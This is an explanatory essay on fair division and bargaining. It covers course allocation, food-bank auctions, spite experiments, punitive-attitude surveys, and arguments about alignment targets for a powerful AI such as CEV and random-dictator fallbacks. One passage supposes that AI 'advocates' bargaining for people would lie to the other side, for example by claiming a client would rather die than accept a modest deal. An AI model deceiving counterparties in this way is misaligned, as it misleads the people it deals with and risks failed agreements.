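That matters because a schedule combines several courses. Suppose a student values four courses at 90, 60, 55 and 30, and can afford either the first and last or the middle two. The first pair is worth 120 to her and the second 115. If she mistakenly rates her favourite at 80, the computer will give her the middle two, even though she has ranked all four correctly. The experiment helped persuade Wharton to adopt the system, and the school used the findings in designing how students report their preferences.

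It is less clear whether a business school is large enough for students to do best by reporting their preferences honestly. A 2023 post on a market design blog, *Further progress on course allocation, by Budish, Gao, Othman, Rubinstein and Zhang*, points out that theorems about very large markets don't guarantee this at realistic sizes. A school with 1,700 students can still have a 20-seat seminar, where one student's request may affect the price. The post adds that profitable lies were not easy to find and that the problem seems fixable.

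### Food banks

Feeding America, a network of more than 200 food banks in the United States, distributes about 300 million pounds of donated food a year, mostly by the truckload. Until 2005, food banks waited in a queue, and each could accept or refuse whatever was available when its turn came. The head office didn't know what food banks already had from local donors, so it could offer them food they had plenty of, such as potatoes in Idaho, the state that grows the most.

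In 2005 the network switched to auctions in an internal currency. The economist Canice Prendergast, who helped design them, describes the results in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022). Food banks that serve more poor people receive more of the currency, so budgets are closer to equal per client than per food bank. Twice a day, food banks submit sealed bids for truckloads of food, and the highest bidder wins the load and pays its bid. The network then returns this currency to all the food banks according to need. A food bank can also bid a negative amount and receive currency for taking a load that nobody wants.

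Food banks chose very different food from what they had received under the queue. Smaller ones tended to leave popular items, such as cereal, to others and buy larger quantities of cheaper food. Prendergast estimated that this sorting made the food 21% more valuable to the food banks. The supply of food also rose by about 100 million pounds a year, though it is hard to know how much of that increase would have happened anyway.

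The winner of these auctions pays its own bid, so food banks have a reason to bid less than a load is worth to them. By the large-market test, Feeding America chose a worse rule than Wharton did. But its bidders have an easier task, because they decide about a few truckloads at a time, can learn the usual prices from earlier auctions, and can correct a mistake the next day. A Wharton student has to rate many courses before seeing any of their prices.

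### Advocates that bargain for their owners

Some people hope that AI systems could report people's preferences and bargain for them. In a 2021 online discussion about how a powerful AI might serve many people, one participant proposed that everyone should bargain over the future, with everyone's death as the fallback point. Because people would have reasons to misstate what they want, each would have an AI advocate, or "AI lawyer", to make the best possible case for them. Nobody would have a reason to lie to their own advocate, and skilled negotiators would have no advantage.

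An advocate that understood its client well might also avoid the kind of mistakes Wharton students made in their ratings. But another participant objected that the advocate has the same incentive to lie to the other side as its client does. It might claim that its client would rather die than accept a modest share, hoping to rule out all but the better agreements. Its only reason not to is the risk that others do the same and no agreement is left. Even if each advocate balances a better agreement against that risk as well as it can for its own client, there is still some chance that they fail to agree and everyone dies. The participant added that if the outcome of failure were less severe, advocates would be bolder and failure more likely.

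In the negotiation over the trees, for example, Ben's advocate knows exactly what he wants, but it would still ask for 6.5 because it doesn't know what Ann would pay. If failing to agree also led to a lawsuit that cost Ben 4, his advocate would lower the price to 4.5. Any deal would then be better than none for the two of them together, but the advocate would still estimate a 45% chance that Ann refuses.

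The participant who proposed the advocates agreed that they were not very satisfactory and suggested several alternatives. An AI could learn what people want from records that predate the bargaining, when they had no reason to mislead it, but those records might contain too little information. Perfect lie detectors could enforce honesty, but they might miss people who deceive themselves. A cleverer procedure might reward honesty, but most known procedures that do this rely on payments, which may not mean much when people are bargaining over the whole future.

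The objection is much weaker when thousands of people trade at common prices. It matters most for promises between two neighbours and for payments toward public goods.

Eidenmüller (2024), in *Game Over*, expects AI to make lying harder. He thinks algorithms will infer people's real interests from their behaviour, words and body language, and will quickly check claims about their alternatives against public information. This might save deals that now fail because of bluffing, but it could be unfair if only one side has such tools. For example, if Ann learned that Ben would accept as little as 3 for his trees, she could offer 3.01 and keep nearly the whole gain.

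### Experiments with AI agents

The evidence so far on AI agents that trade for people comes mostly from small artificial markets. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports a randomized experiment in which people bargained in groups of three and could use the same AI model as an advisor, a coach, or a delegate that bargained for them. People preferred the advisor, which left them more control, but groups gained the most when they could use delegates. About half of the extra gain went to people who didn't use one, which suggests that delegates found trades that benefited both sides rather than just taking more for their users.

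Qian and colleagues had 216 people, agents based on language models, and Bayesian agents play the same bargaining game. A Bayesian agent is a program that estimates how likely the other players are to want various things and updates those estimates when they accept or refuse an offer. The Bayesian agents gained the most by making aggressive offers. People and language models gained similar amounts, but the language models made more cautious offers, which others usually accepted.

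*Choose Your Agent* used equally capable agents throughout, so it doesn't show whether people with better agents get better terms. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined this more directly by having language models negotiate with each other as buyers and sellers. Some models consistently got better deals than others. The models also made costly mistakes, such as going over budget or accepting unreasonable prices.

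Cosmos Institute's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* describes a future in which large numbers of personal agents negotiate on people's behalf. It draws on *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) by Tomašev and colleagues, which discusses giving each user's agent the same starting budget, along the lines of Dworkin's auction. Equal budgets would give owners equal buying power, but their agents might still differ in negotiating skill. If Ann and Ben haggled over X and Y through agents of unequal skill, the better agent could win up to the whole gain from trade for its owner. The equal-split guarantee would still protect the other owner, provided their agent understood what they wanted.

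## Who gains and who loses against the status quo

The equal-split guarantee gives each person at least what an equal share is worth to them, but that can be less than what they have now. Suppose Ben already owns all of X and half of Y, while Ann owns the other half of Y. His property is worth 6 + 2 = 8 to him, and hers is worth 1 to her. If they pool everything, split it equally and trade at market prices, Ann goes from 1 to 6.67 and Ben goes from 8 to 5. Ben loses more than a third of what he had, but the guarantee still holds because he values an equal split at 5.

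The participant who proposed dividing the universe in 2010 expected it to be a great improvement on the status quo. To see who would agree, we can take each person in turn and add up

A person's gain or loss from equal division and trade is the value to them of their new share, minus the value to them of what they have now, plus the value to them of the change in everyone else's shares.

The person gains if the total is positive. Both parts use that person's own scale, so the test doesn't compare one person's gains with another's. The second part is zero for people who care only about themselves. For everyone else it can be positive or negative, and it can outweigh the first part.

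### People who care only about their own share

Self-interested people gain from equal division if it increases their share. The bank UBS estimated that the world's adults owned about $454 trillion at the end of 2022, an average of about $85,000 each. Just over half of them had less than $10,000, and about 13% had more than $100,000. So roughly one adult in seven had more than an equal share, including many who don't think of themselves as rich. The median adult in the United States had about $108,000 and would have lost from an equal division of the world's wealth.

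Growth can make up for such losses. The table shows how much total wealth would have to grow for an equal share to match what someone has today, if the number of adults stays the same.

| Wealth today | Growth needed | Time needed at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | none | none |
| $108,000 | 1.3 times | 8 years |
| $1 million | 12 times | 83 years |
| $1 billion | 12,000 times | 317 years |
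| $100 billion | 1.2 million times | 473 years |

However, this compares a future share with present wealth. If total wealth grows twelvefold whether or not anyone divides it, the millionaire could have expected about $12 million without the division, so the division costs him about $11 million. Growth helps him only if it depends on the division, for example because a project can't go ahead until everyone agrees how to share the proceeds.

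The result also depends on who receives a share. If children are included, an equal share falls to about $57,000 for each of 8 billion people, but a couple with two children gets $227,000. The figures leave out earning power, so a young surgeon who still owes more than she owns appears very poor. If the group divides only property, she receives a full share and keeps her salary.

Nobody owns the distant stars yet, so the status quo here means who would probably end up owning them without a division. Suppose 1,000 of the world's 10 billion people would get all of them. If nobody can tell who those people will be, everyone has a one-in-ten-million chance of getting ten million times an equal share. That averages out to one equal share, so anyone who dislikes risk would rather have the equal share for certain. Someone who already expects to be among the 1,000 would lose almost all of what she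 expected, but she may not mind much if her equal share of a hundred billion stars is enough for everything she wants to do.

### Altruists

An altruist can lose from equal division despite becoming much richer. Suppose a cause receives 10,000 units a year from 10,000 people, who each give 1 unit, mostly because their neighbours would think badly of them if they didn't. After the division, everyone has 1,000 units a year and no longer needs the neighbours' good opinion, so only altruists give. If there are fewer than ten altruists, the cause receives less than before even if they give everything, and they are worse off by their own standards.

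In general, the cause loses if the fraction of altruists is smaller than the old donation divided by the new share, here 1/1,000. With a share of 20 units, the threshold would be 5%, or 500 people. If altruists kept half of their shares for their families, twice as many would be needed. Growth helps altruists by lowering this threshold, but the cause still loses if there are no altruists.

The others might stop giving if they gave only to conform. Moorhouse and MacAskill, in their essay for Forethought, note that people today have strong practical reasons to conform to the morals of those around them, because anyone who acts on very unusual views risks disapproval and may find it harder to trade. Someone with a thousand times as much to live on can withstand more disapproval. But Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that pressure can change what people believe. The Mormon Church endorsed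 polygamy until 1890, when it gave the practice up under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Similarly, some of the 10,000 may have come to care about the cause.

Forethought's essay gives several reasons to doubt that people will become more altruistic once they have time to think. People with very different morals now agree that health and wealth are valuable, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, they may find they agree about little else. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views haven't had much time to diverge. And even if people worked out what would be best through better reasoning, they might not be interested in acting on it.

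An altruist can also lose because of what other people do with their new wealth. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and it now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. Someone who cares mainly about animals might expect ten billion rich people to eat more meat than people do today. She can pay some of them to stop, as Victoria did with Paul, but an equal share isn't enough to pay many.

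### Punishers

Ben might want Ann to fare badly because he thinks she deserves it. We can write the utility of such a punisher as

ln(own share) − *k* × ln(target's share).

Because of the logarithms, doubling a share counts the same whatever its size, and *k* is the weight of the punisher's grudge against the target. Suppose the division takes the punisher from 5 to 10 and the target from 1 to 10. The punisher gains ln 2, or 0.69, from his own share and loses *k* × ln 10, or 2.30*k*, from the increase in the target's. He is worse off if *k* is more than 0.30.

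At that point, doubling his own share still matters more than three times as much to him as halving his target's. He loses because the target started with so little and gained so much more. Small grudges also add up. Someone who gives a weight of 0.01 to each of 31 people who go from 1 to 10 loses as much as if he gave a weight of 0.31 to just one of them.

A punisher may still gain if the total grows and everyone's share grows with it. The table shows how far above 10 both shares must rise for him to break even.

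| Weight of the grudge (*k*) | Further growth needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | none |
| 0.5 | 2.5 times |
| 0.8 | about 310 times |
| 0.9 | almost a million times |
| 1 or more | no amount is enough |

A grudge against someone rich has the opposite effect. If the division takes the target from 50 to 10, the punisher gains 1.61*k* on top of the 0.69 from his own share. So a division that raises the poor and lowers the rich pleases people who resent the rich and offends those who look down on the poor. (All of this concerns only how much the target has, and not what the punisher might do to the target with his own new resources.)

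### People who want power over others

Suppose a village has a landowner with 100 units and 99 villagers with 1 unit each. The landowner can pay 40 villagers 1 unit each to do as he says for a year. After an equal division, everyone has 1.99 units. If people now want 1.99 units to serve him for a year, he can hire only one person, and that takes everything he has.

Growth doesn't help someone who wants other people to obey him. If everyone's share rises to 2,000, the price of a year's obedience is likely to rise too, because people with 2,000 of their own have little reason to take orders for less. Machines could serve him, but that won't satisfy him if he wants people to depend on him. Growth doesn't help someone who wants to be the richest person in the village either.

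Many powerful people want power mainly for what it brings, such as safety or comfort, and an equal share in a rich world could give them these things. It would not satisfy a ruler who wants power for its own sake. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on how extreme ideologies could affect the distant future, describes North Korea, where the regime denies basic freedoms to 26 million people, nearly half of whom are malnourished. An equal division would make nearly all North Koreans much better off by their own standards, but their rulers would lose power.

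Some people want power for a cause, such as the fanatics the essay describes, who would accept only the total victory of their ideology. Under equal division, a movement with a thousandth of the world's people would get a thousandth of the world's resources and could live by its own rules within that share. If its members care about what happens in the rest of the world, they would not consider this a victory.

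### The 2010 exchange

The cases of the altruist and the punisher both came up in replies to the 2010 proposal. One participant objected that an altruist could lose if selfish people sufficiently outnumbered altruists who would punish them for being selfish. In such a world, some selfish people behave well because they fear punishment. Once they have secure shares, they have less to fear and may behave like the former donors to the cause.

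The proposer replied that people with strongly negative-sum preferences could be worse off too, if their targets became better off. But this would happen only if punishment was central to what they wanted, and power over their own share didn't make up for seeing their intended victims live better. The proposer didn't believe that any human was like that. On this view, people's preferences differ a great deal, but only within limits that all humans share, so we should doubt that a professed wish far outside those limits is part of what someone really wants.

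The reply has two weaknesses. First, as the calculation above showed, a punisher can lose even if he cares much more about his own share than about his target's. Second, it doesn't address the altruist, who loses if there are too few others like her, even if her wishes aren't unusual.

Still, the proposer was imagining a division of the whole universe, which strengthens the claim about punishers. An equal share of the universe is so much more than anyone has now that a moderate grudge would hardly matter. With *k* = 0.5, the punisher breaks even once both shares reach 25 units. Only people with a *k* close to 1 or above would lose, so the number of losers depends on how strong real people's grudges are.

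### Paying to make others poorer

Economists have measured spite by letting people pay to destroy other people's money. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, report an experiment with 116 people, mostly students, in groups of four. Everyone first won or lost money by betting. Two members of each group also received extra money because their surnames came first in the alphabet. By then, the favoured two had about £11 each on average and the other two about £6.

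Each person could then reduce the others' winnings by giving up some of their own. Destroying a pound cost 2, 5, 10 or 25 pence, depending on the session. Nobody could gain money by doing this, and the decisions were anonymous and final, so nobody had a reputation to protect. Even so, 62.5% of the participants destroyed some of the others' money, and the average participant lost almost half of their earnings.

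The price made little difference. Zizzo and Oswald had expected hardly anyone to pay 25 pence, but people only began to destroy noticeably less at that price. Confusion about the rules doesn't seem to explain the result. Among people who appeared to understand the experiment, an extra spoken explanation lowered the share who destroyed money from 67% to 58% but raised the amounts they destroyed.

We can roughly estimate *k* from these prices. Someone with £6 who pays 25 pence to take a pound from someone with £11 gives up about 4% of their own money to reduce the other person's by 9%. By the formula for punishers, this is worthwhile for small amounts only if *k* is at least 0.46. At a price of 2 pence, a *k* of 0.04 is enough. So grudges large enough to matter in a division of the world's present wealth may not be rare. But people may be less careful with a few pounds they have just won than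 with their savings, so we can't apply these figures to whole fortunes.

Most participants took at least as much from a richer player as from a poorer one. Those who had received no gifts also cared whether others had deserved their money. This looks more like a dislike of unfair inequality than a general wish to hurt people, and an equal division would remove much of that inequality.

Favoured players destroyed money too. Zizzo and Oswald suggest that these players expected the others to destroy their money and retaliated in advance. A later experiment in Zizzo's *Fear the Evil Eye* offers some support. The computer carried out the decisions of only one randomly chosen participant, so anyone whose decision counted had nothing to retaliate against. Almost half of the participants still destroyed money, but they eliminated only about 23% of the others' earnings.

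In another kind of experiment, people punish those who help them. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) compared groups from 16 places around the world. Each member of a group of four received 20 tokens and could keep them or put them into a common project. For every token in the project, each of the four received 0.4 tokens. After seeing what the others had contributed, members could pay one token to reduce another member's tokens by three.

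People punished low contributors, as expected, but Herrmann and colleagues found that in some places they punished high contributors just as much. The differences between places were very large. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment*, which discusses these results, describes students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich as quick to cooperate. In Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens, a substantial number of students paid to punish people who were more generous than they were, even though they benefited from that generosity.

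*Explaining Antisocial Punishment* notes that such punishment has led some researchers to look more closely at spite and extreme competitiveness as motives. Some of it may also be revenge by people who were punished for contributing too little and guessed who had punished them. A one-off division of resources gives less occasion for revenge. But if the motive is competitiveness, the punishers resemble the landowner who wanted to be the richest person in the village, and equal shares would disappoint them.

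Both sets of experiments show that many people will pay to make others worse off, which is evidence against the idea that spite is foreign to human nature. They can't show whether anyone is mainly punitive, because a student who spends a pound to destroy four pounds of someone else's money may not think about it again.

### Who deserves to suffer

People hold more extreme views about those they consider evil. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in six countries, which counted respondents as strongly punitive only if they gave three consistent answers. They had to agree that if there were no hell, people ought to build one so that the wicked would suffer terribly and without end. They also had to choose "forever" from 11 answers when asked how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and say that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. Between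 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan met all three conditions, as did 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

To exclude careless answers, the researchers started with 2,980 participants and dropped those who failed attention checks, gave impossible birth years or contradicted themselves. The proportion of participants who met all three conditions was much the same without these exclusions, and someone answering at random would be unlikely to meet all three. A reader still suspected that the remaining Chinese answers were less reliable than the American and British ones, because so many Chinese participants had failed the checks.

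One percent of humanity is about 80 million people, so someone who meant these answers would object to 80 million equal shares. But people can agree with a statement about hell without giving anything up, and the survey did not measure what they would give up to have evil people punished. They also may not have thought much about the question before. In a survey by the Pew Research Center (2021), 23% of American adults said they had thought "a lot" in the past year about questions such as whether suffering has a purpose and why bad things happen to people.

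History offers evidence about what people will give up. The essay on fanaticism finds that fanatical ideologies were a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. The most devoted followers, such as suicide bombers, gave their lives to kill others. Yet many of them probably believed that they were defending their own side or bringing about a better world, and would not have wanted to kill anyone if they had believed something else. The essay also warns against assuming that all fanatics are alike, since some followers merely conformed and many fanatics can change their minds.

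This matters because the 2010 claim was about what people really want, rather than what they say or do in the heat of the moment. If punitive wishes rest on factual mistakes, better information could remove them. But the essay on fanaticism argues that fanatics may keep their values even after reflecting under ideal conditions, and that they resist reflection because they are certain they are right.

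The claim that no human is mainly punitive is too strong on the present evidence. A substantial minority say they have wishes that would make them mainly punitive, and some people have died acting on such wishes. It is much less certain how many would still prefer the status quo to a share of the universe if their enemies also received a share.

### Why no change may benefit everyone

A small group might not include any such people, but among billions there are likely to be some. Thomas Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) examines several proposals for whose wishes a powerful AI should serve, and argues that no such AI could be a Pareto improvement on having none.

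His argument needs only two people, Bob and Dave. Bob regards Dave as a heretic and believes that anyone with great power has a duty to punish heretics. Bob would consider an AI that neglected this duty unethical, and he thinks letting an unethical AI determine the world's future is worse than having no AI at all. Dave doesn't want to be punished. So compared with having no AI, Dave is worse off if the AI punishes him, and Bob is worse off if it doesn't. The AI therefore makes at least one person worse off, whatever it does for the other eight billion.

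Cederborg stresses that Bob's morality consists of common parts. Many people think that an armed police officer who ignores a shooting fails in a serious duty. They may also think that someone who witnesses a terrible crime and doesn't bother to call the police is a bad person, whatever good they do later. It is also common to believe that wrongdoers deserve punishment, and to feel that it matters who holds power, not just how things turn out. Bob combines these attitudes and gives them great weight.

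In an online discussion, another participant replied to Cederborg with an example about cake. Nine heretics and one fanatic each have a piece of cake, and there are 20 more pieces to share out. The heretics care only about their own cake and not being tortured. The fanatic likes cake and torture, and counts every piece a heretic gets as losing one of his own.

| How to share 20 extra pieces | Change for each heretic | Change for the fanatic |
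|---|---|---|
| Equally, 2 each | +2 | 2 − 18 = −16 |
| 1 to each heretic, 11 to the fanatic | +1 | 11 − 9 = +2 |

The second row is a Pareto improvement on the status quo and involves no torture. The participant argued that if there is enough to gain, one can compensate people who dislike others' gains. Fanatics and heretics already trade with each other, which suggests that they can tolerate each other's gains.

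In this example, however, equal division leaves the fanatic worse off than the status quo, and further trade cannot fix this if the heretics must keep their extra cake. He would need at least half of the new pieces to be no worse off, although he is only one person in ten. The example therefore supports the idea that some change could benefit everyone, but not that equal division would.

Cederborg replied that Bob, unlike the fanatic with the cake, would not drop his objection in exchange for anything. Bob objects to being ruled by an unethical AI, and more cake doesn't make the AI more ethical. The other participant suggested avoiding this objection by creating either an AI that is unable to punish Dave, and so has no duty to, or many AIs of roughly human ability, none of which determines the world's future. Cederborg answered that Bob would see creating such AIs as just another way of neglecting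 the duty.

They also disagreed about whether Bob would keep his values if he knew more and had thought longer. The other participant gave about a 20% chance that he would not, and about a 20% chance that objections like his really do rule out every Pareto improvement, but warned that these estimates were not very stable. Cederborg answered that it doesn't matter whether Bob himself changes his mind, because if even one person in a billion keeps values like his, there are still eight such people.

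The experiments and the survey don't prove that anyone like Bob exists. The people who paid to destroy money did so less at higher prices, which suggests that they were weighing costs. But one exception among billions of people would be enough, and studies of a few thousand can't rule one out. A proposal to divide the world's existing wealth would also meet objections from people who aren't fanatics, because without growth, one adult in seven has an ordinary financial reason to refuse.

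### Weaker standards

If no change can pass a test that gives everyone a veto, a group has to use a weaker test. It might leave out the few people who can't be satisfied and look for a change that benefits everyone else. Cederborg warns that this gives the most influence to people who are only slightly less extreme than those left out. Someone who would accept only very demanding terms can insist on them, and they may concern how others must live. In the cake example, the fanatic received eleven times as much as each heretic because he was so hard to please.

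Economists often ask instead whether the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they don't pay them. Under this test, known as the Kaldor–Hicks test, a group can go ahead over the objections of a millionaire who could in principle be paid off. But a change can count as an improvement even when the losers end up with nothing, and Bob still has a veto, since no payment would be enough for him.

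A group could also require that nearly everyone gains. Dividing the world's present wealth equally would probably benefit most people who care mainly about themselves and their families, and if the total grew enough, most of the rest would gain too. But even if 99% gained, about 80 million people would lose, and this standard would not protect them however much they lost.

The group could instead require only that nobody has less for their own use than before. It can meet this standard by exempting existing property, so that Ben keeps what is worth 8 to him and he and Ann split only what they discover later. Bob can't block such a change, because his objection isn't about his own share. But the standard also ignores the altruist whose cause has lost its donors, and she may reasonably object that her concern for others counts for as little as Bob's wish to see them punished.

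## How spite and threats affect trade from equal shares

A person can resent how well others do and still want to trade with them. In the running example, a spiteful Ben drives a harder bargain than a selfish Ben would, but he and Ann can still make a deal. Spite does far more damage when owners can use their shares to hurt each other.

### Spite between two people

Suppose Ben subtracts *k* times the value of Ann's share from the value of his own, while Ann still cares only about her own share. As before, she gives him her half-unit of Y in return for some X. She ends up with a fraction *s* of X, worth 8*s* to her. He gets the rest of X and all of Y, worth 10 − 6*s* to him before he subtracts anything.

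Ann accepts if 8*s* is at least 5, so *s* must be at least 0.625. The equal split is worth 5 − 5*k* to Ben, so he accepts if

10 − 6*s* − 8*ks* ≥ 5 − 5*k*, or *s* ≤ (5 + 5*k*)/(6 + 8*k*).

| Ben's spite (*k*) | Most X that Ben will let Ann have | Worth to Ann | Ben's share, before he subtracts anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.833 | 6.67 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.714 | 5.71 | 5.71 |
| 10 | 0.640 | 5.12 | 6.16 |
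| Extremely large | 0.625 | 5 | 6.25 |

(The size of *k* depends on the figures we use for Ann. If hers were ten times as large, a *k* of 0.1 would describe the same Ben.)

However large *k* is, Ben's limit stays a little above 0.625, so there is always some trade that both prefer to the equal split. Spite rules out only the deals that are best for Ann. If they always settled halfway between their limits, a *k* of 1 would lower the value of Ann's share from 5.83 to 5.36 and raise Ben's from 5.63 to 5.98, which gives Ben a reason to seem more spiteful than he is.

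Trade depends on people rating the goods differently. A selfish Ben would give up to two thirds of a unit of X for a unit of Y. A spiteful Ben rates the goods partly by what they are worth to Ann. At a *k* of 1 he would give at most 0.43 units of X, and as *k* grows, this figure approaches a quarter of a unit, the least Ann would accept. Ben would rate the goods exactly as she does only if he cared about nothing except Ann's loss, and then he would have nothing to gain from trade.

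Deals can disappear sooner if the spite is mutual. Ann and Ben then each want their own gain to be at least some multiple of the other's, which is possible only if the product of the two multiples is at most 1. If each subtracts half of the other's value, Ann can end up with between 0.68 and 0.75 of X. If each subtracts all of it, the only possible deal gives her 0.714, and neither comes out ahead once the other's gain is subtracted. If each subtracts more than that, they will keep the equal split.

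### Spite in a market

When Ben is the only person Ann can trade with, he can hurt her by refusing. In a large market, somebody else will sell to her at the same price, so Ben only gives up his own gain by refusing.

Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2009) prove a general version of this in *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*. They assume that people always want more for themselves, take prices as given, and rank the things they might own in the same order whatever other people have. Such people buy what selfish people would, so the equilibrium prices and purchases are the same. Nobody could tell from the sales records whether the buyers were spiteful, generous or indifferent to each other.

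Spite still affects how satisfied people are with the result. In the market with Ann, Dora and Ben, trade raised the value of everyone's share from 3.33 to 4. Suppose a market has thousands of people like them, and each person's satisfaction is the value of their own share minus twice the average value of the others' shares. Trade then lowers everyone's satisfaction from 3.33 − 6.67 = −3.33 to 4 − 8 = −4, so everyone would vote to ban it. But while trade is legal, each person gains 0.67 by trading, and staying out hardly changes the others' average. Everyone therefore trades voluntarily and ends up less satisfied than with an equal split, so the equal-split guarantee fails for all of them.

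These people would be happier still if someone destroyed all the goods, because each would then be at 0. Dufwenberg and colleagues call a similar pair of people a hateful society. They exclude such cases by assuming that a group can always divide additional resources so that everyone is better off. Under this assumption, every efficient outcome would also be efficient if everyone were selfish, and a market can reach it if the group first redistributes what people own.

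In the example, this assumption holds if people subtract less than the full average of the others' values. The market outcome is then also efficient. Suppose a change made someone more satisfied and no one less satisfied, counting spite. The other shares gained at least as much on average as the share that gained least, so if that share had lost value, spite could not have made up for its owner's loss. This means no share would be worth less to its owner than before, and at least one would be worth more. Trade in the market leaves no such improvement available.

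Velez (2016), in *Fairness and externalities*, reaches a similar condition for groups in which each person gets one object and some money, such as housemates dividing rooms and rent. People care about the whole division, including what others get. A division passes Foley's original test if nobody would prefer the division that results from changing places with someone else. The divisions that pass are those that a market with equal incomes would produce. Such divisions exist and are efficient if people's concern for each other's money is linear, there is enough money to share out, and a dollar given to one person matters more to that person than to all the others combined. In a group of 101, this last condition holds if everyone minds another person's dollar as much as losing nine tenths of a cent, but fails if everyone minds it as much as losing two cents.

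Velez assumes that people care about how much others receive, but not about which of them receives it. The results therefore cover a general dislike of other people's wealth, but not a desire to punish particular people.

Some people are bothered more by what others could buy than by what they actually buy. Dufwenberg and colleagues give the example of Adam, who is allergic to apples. He doesn't want the apples Eve buys, but he may envy the budget that let her buy them, since he could have spent it on pears. If everyone has the same budget and faces the same prices, Adam has no reason for this kind of envy, though he might still wish Eve's budget were smaller than his.

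Spite affects behaviour again when people decide something together. Dufwenberg and colleagues imagine a firm with one large shareholder and many small ones, where the small ones together own more than half. The firm's profits hardly matter to each small shareholder, so if they envy the large one, they might vote for lower profits. Heidhues and Riedel (2007), in *Do social preferences matter in competitive markets?*, find that concern for others also changes what people buy when there are public goods, and usually when there is uncertainty.

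This effect can be strong enough that Ben won't pay for any flood barrier, even though it would keep his own house dry. At a height of *h* metres, raising the barrier a little further is worth 8 − 2*h* per metre to Ann and 4 − *h* to Ben. If Ben subtracts half of Ann's benefit, he is left with 4 − *h* − ½(8 − 2*h*), which is zero at every height. In their trade of X for Y, the same amount of spite would only lower the most he would let Ann have from 0.83 to 0.75.

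### When owners can use their shares to do harm

A spiteful owner can do worse than refuse a deal. Ben could burn damp leaves on his land so that the smoke drifts into Ann's house, or cut down trees because she loves them. An owner with enough resources might create animals or other beings and treat them badly, knowing that his neighbours would care.

Let *r* be the harm a unit of resources can do, divided by the good it does when someone uses it well. If Ben's values are linear, he gets 1 from a unit he spends on himself and *kr* from a unit he spends on harming others, so he will do harm if *k* is greater than 1/*r*. When *r* is 100, a *k* of just over 0.01 is enough, though a *k* that small would hardly have changed his bargain with Ann. In Zizzo and Oswald's experiment on destroying other players' money, *r* was between 4 and 50.

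The best-known argument about such harm concerns a different fallback point, the random dictator. It came up in a debate about coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for what a very powerful AI should do. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better, then act on the wishes they shared.

One way to settle the remaining disagreements is a parliament, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009 for a different purpose. Each person has a delegate, the delegates bargain and then vote, and the proposal with the most votes wins. But while they bargain, they must act as if the winner will be drawn by lot, with each proposal's chance equal to its share of the votes. This gives minorities bargaining power. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia entry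 on Yudkowsky's proposal, says that a small group who care strongly about animals should be able to protect them this way, because few other people would care much about being allowed to hurt them.

Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, argues that the same rule gives great power to a small group who want everyone else to suffer. Their delegates can vote for the worst punishment they can think of. Because all delegates must act as if votes were lottery tickets, the others have to treat these votes as a small chance of a terrible outcome. They can remove that chance only by offering the punishers something the punishers prefer, such as a milder punishment that is certain. Both sides then vote for the milder punishment, and it wins by a large majority.

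The milder punishment can still be very bad, because the others will agree to it as long as it is better for them than a small chance of the worst one, and a clever enough AI could probably think of something worse than almost any punishment it proposes. Cederborg notes that dropping the lottery rule would also be dangerous, because even a narrow majority could then do whatever it liked to everyone else.

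Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added to the Arbital entry in 2023, and illustrated it with numbers. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, compared with nothing. If one person is drawn to decide everything, the others can expect

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

For the others, that outcome is worse than getting nothing. They would rather let the punishers have all the resources, as long as the punishers did no harm with them. Yudkowsky considered this more than enough reason not to use the random dictator as the fallback point.

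However, the equal split has the same problem if owners may do anything they like within their shares and both harm and benefit are proportional to the resources used.

| | Random dictator | Equal split |
|---|---|---|
| The other 99% | 99% chance of heaven: +0.99 | 99% of resources used well: +0.99 |
| The punishers | 1% chance of hell: −1 | 1% of resources used for harm: −1 |
| Total for the others | −0.01 | −0.01 |

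Under the lottery, the punishers have a one in a hundred chance of controlling everything, whereas under the equal split they are certain to control a hundredth of it.

### How many punishers it takes

If a fraction *p* of people are punishers, the others' fallback is worth (1 − *p*) − *pr*. This is zero when

*p* = 1/(1 + *r*).

If there are more punishers than that, the others would be better off with nothing. In Yudkowsky's example the threshold is 1/101, just under 1%. A reader of Cederborg's post suggested that an example with five people would have been clearer. In a group of five, one punisher is enough to make the others worse off than with nothing if *r* is more than 4.

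A smaller number of punishers can still demand a lot. Since the others' fallback is worth 1 − *p*(1 + *r*), they would give up as much as *p*(1 + *r*) of all the resources to prevent the harm. The table shows the case where 1% of people are punishers.

| Harm compared with benefit (*r*) | Share of punishers at which the others' fallback is worth nothing | Most that 1% could obtain |
|---|---|---|
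| 1 | 50% | 2% of everything |
| 10 | 9.1% | 11% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 51% |
| 100 | 0.99% | everything |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | everything, and some harm as well |

In the last row, the fallback is worth 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, so the others would accept some guaranteed harm to avoid it, as in Cederborg's example.

These figures are upper limits. The fallback point determines which deals the others would accept, but not which of those they will make. They need not concede everything, just as Ben need not let Ann have 0.833 units of X.

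The figures also assume that punishers spend their whole shares on harm. If they spent only a tenth, the threshold for an *r* of 100 would rise from 1% to 9%. In the survey on hell described earlier, at least 11% of respondents in every country gave strongly punitive answers, but they gave up nothing by doing so.

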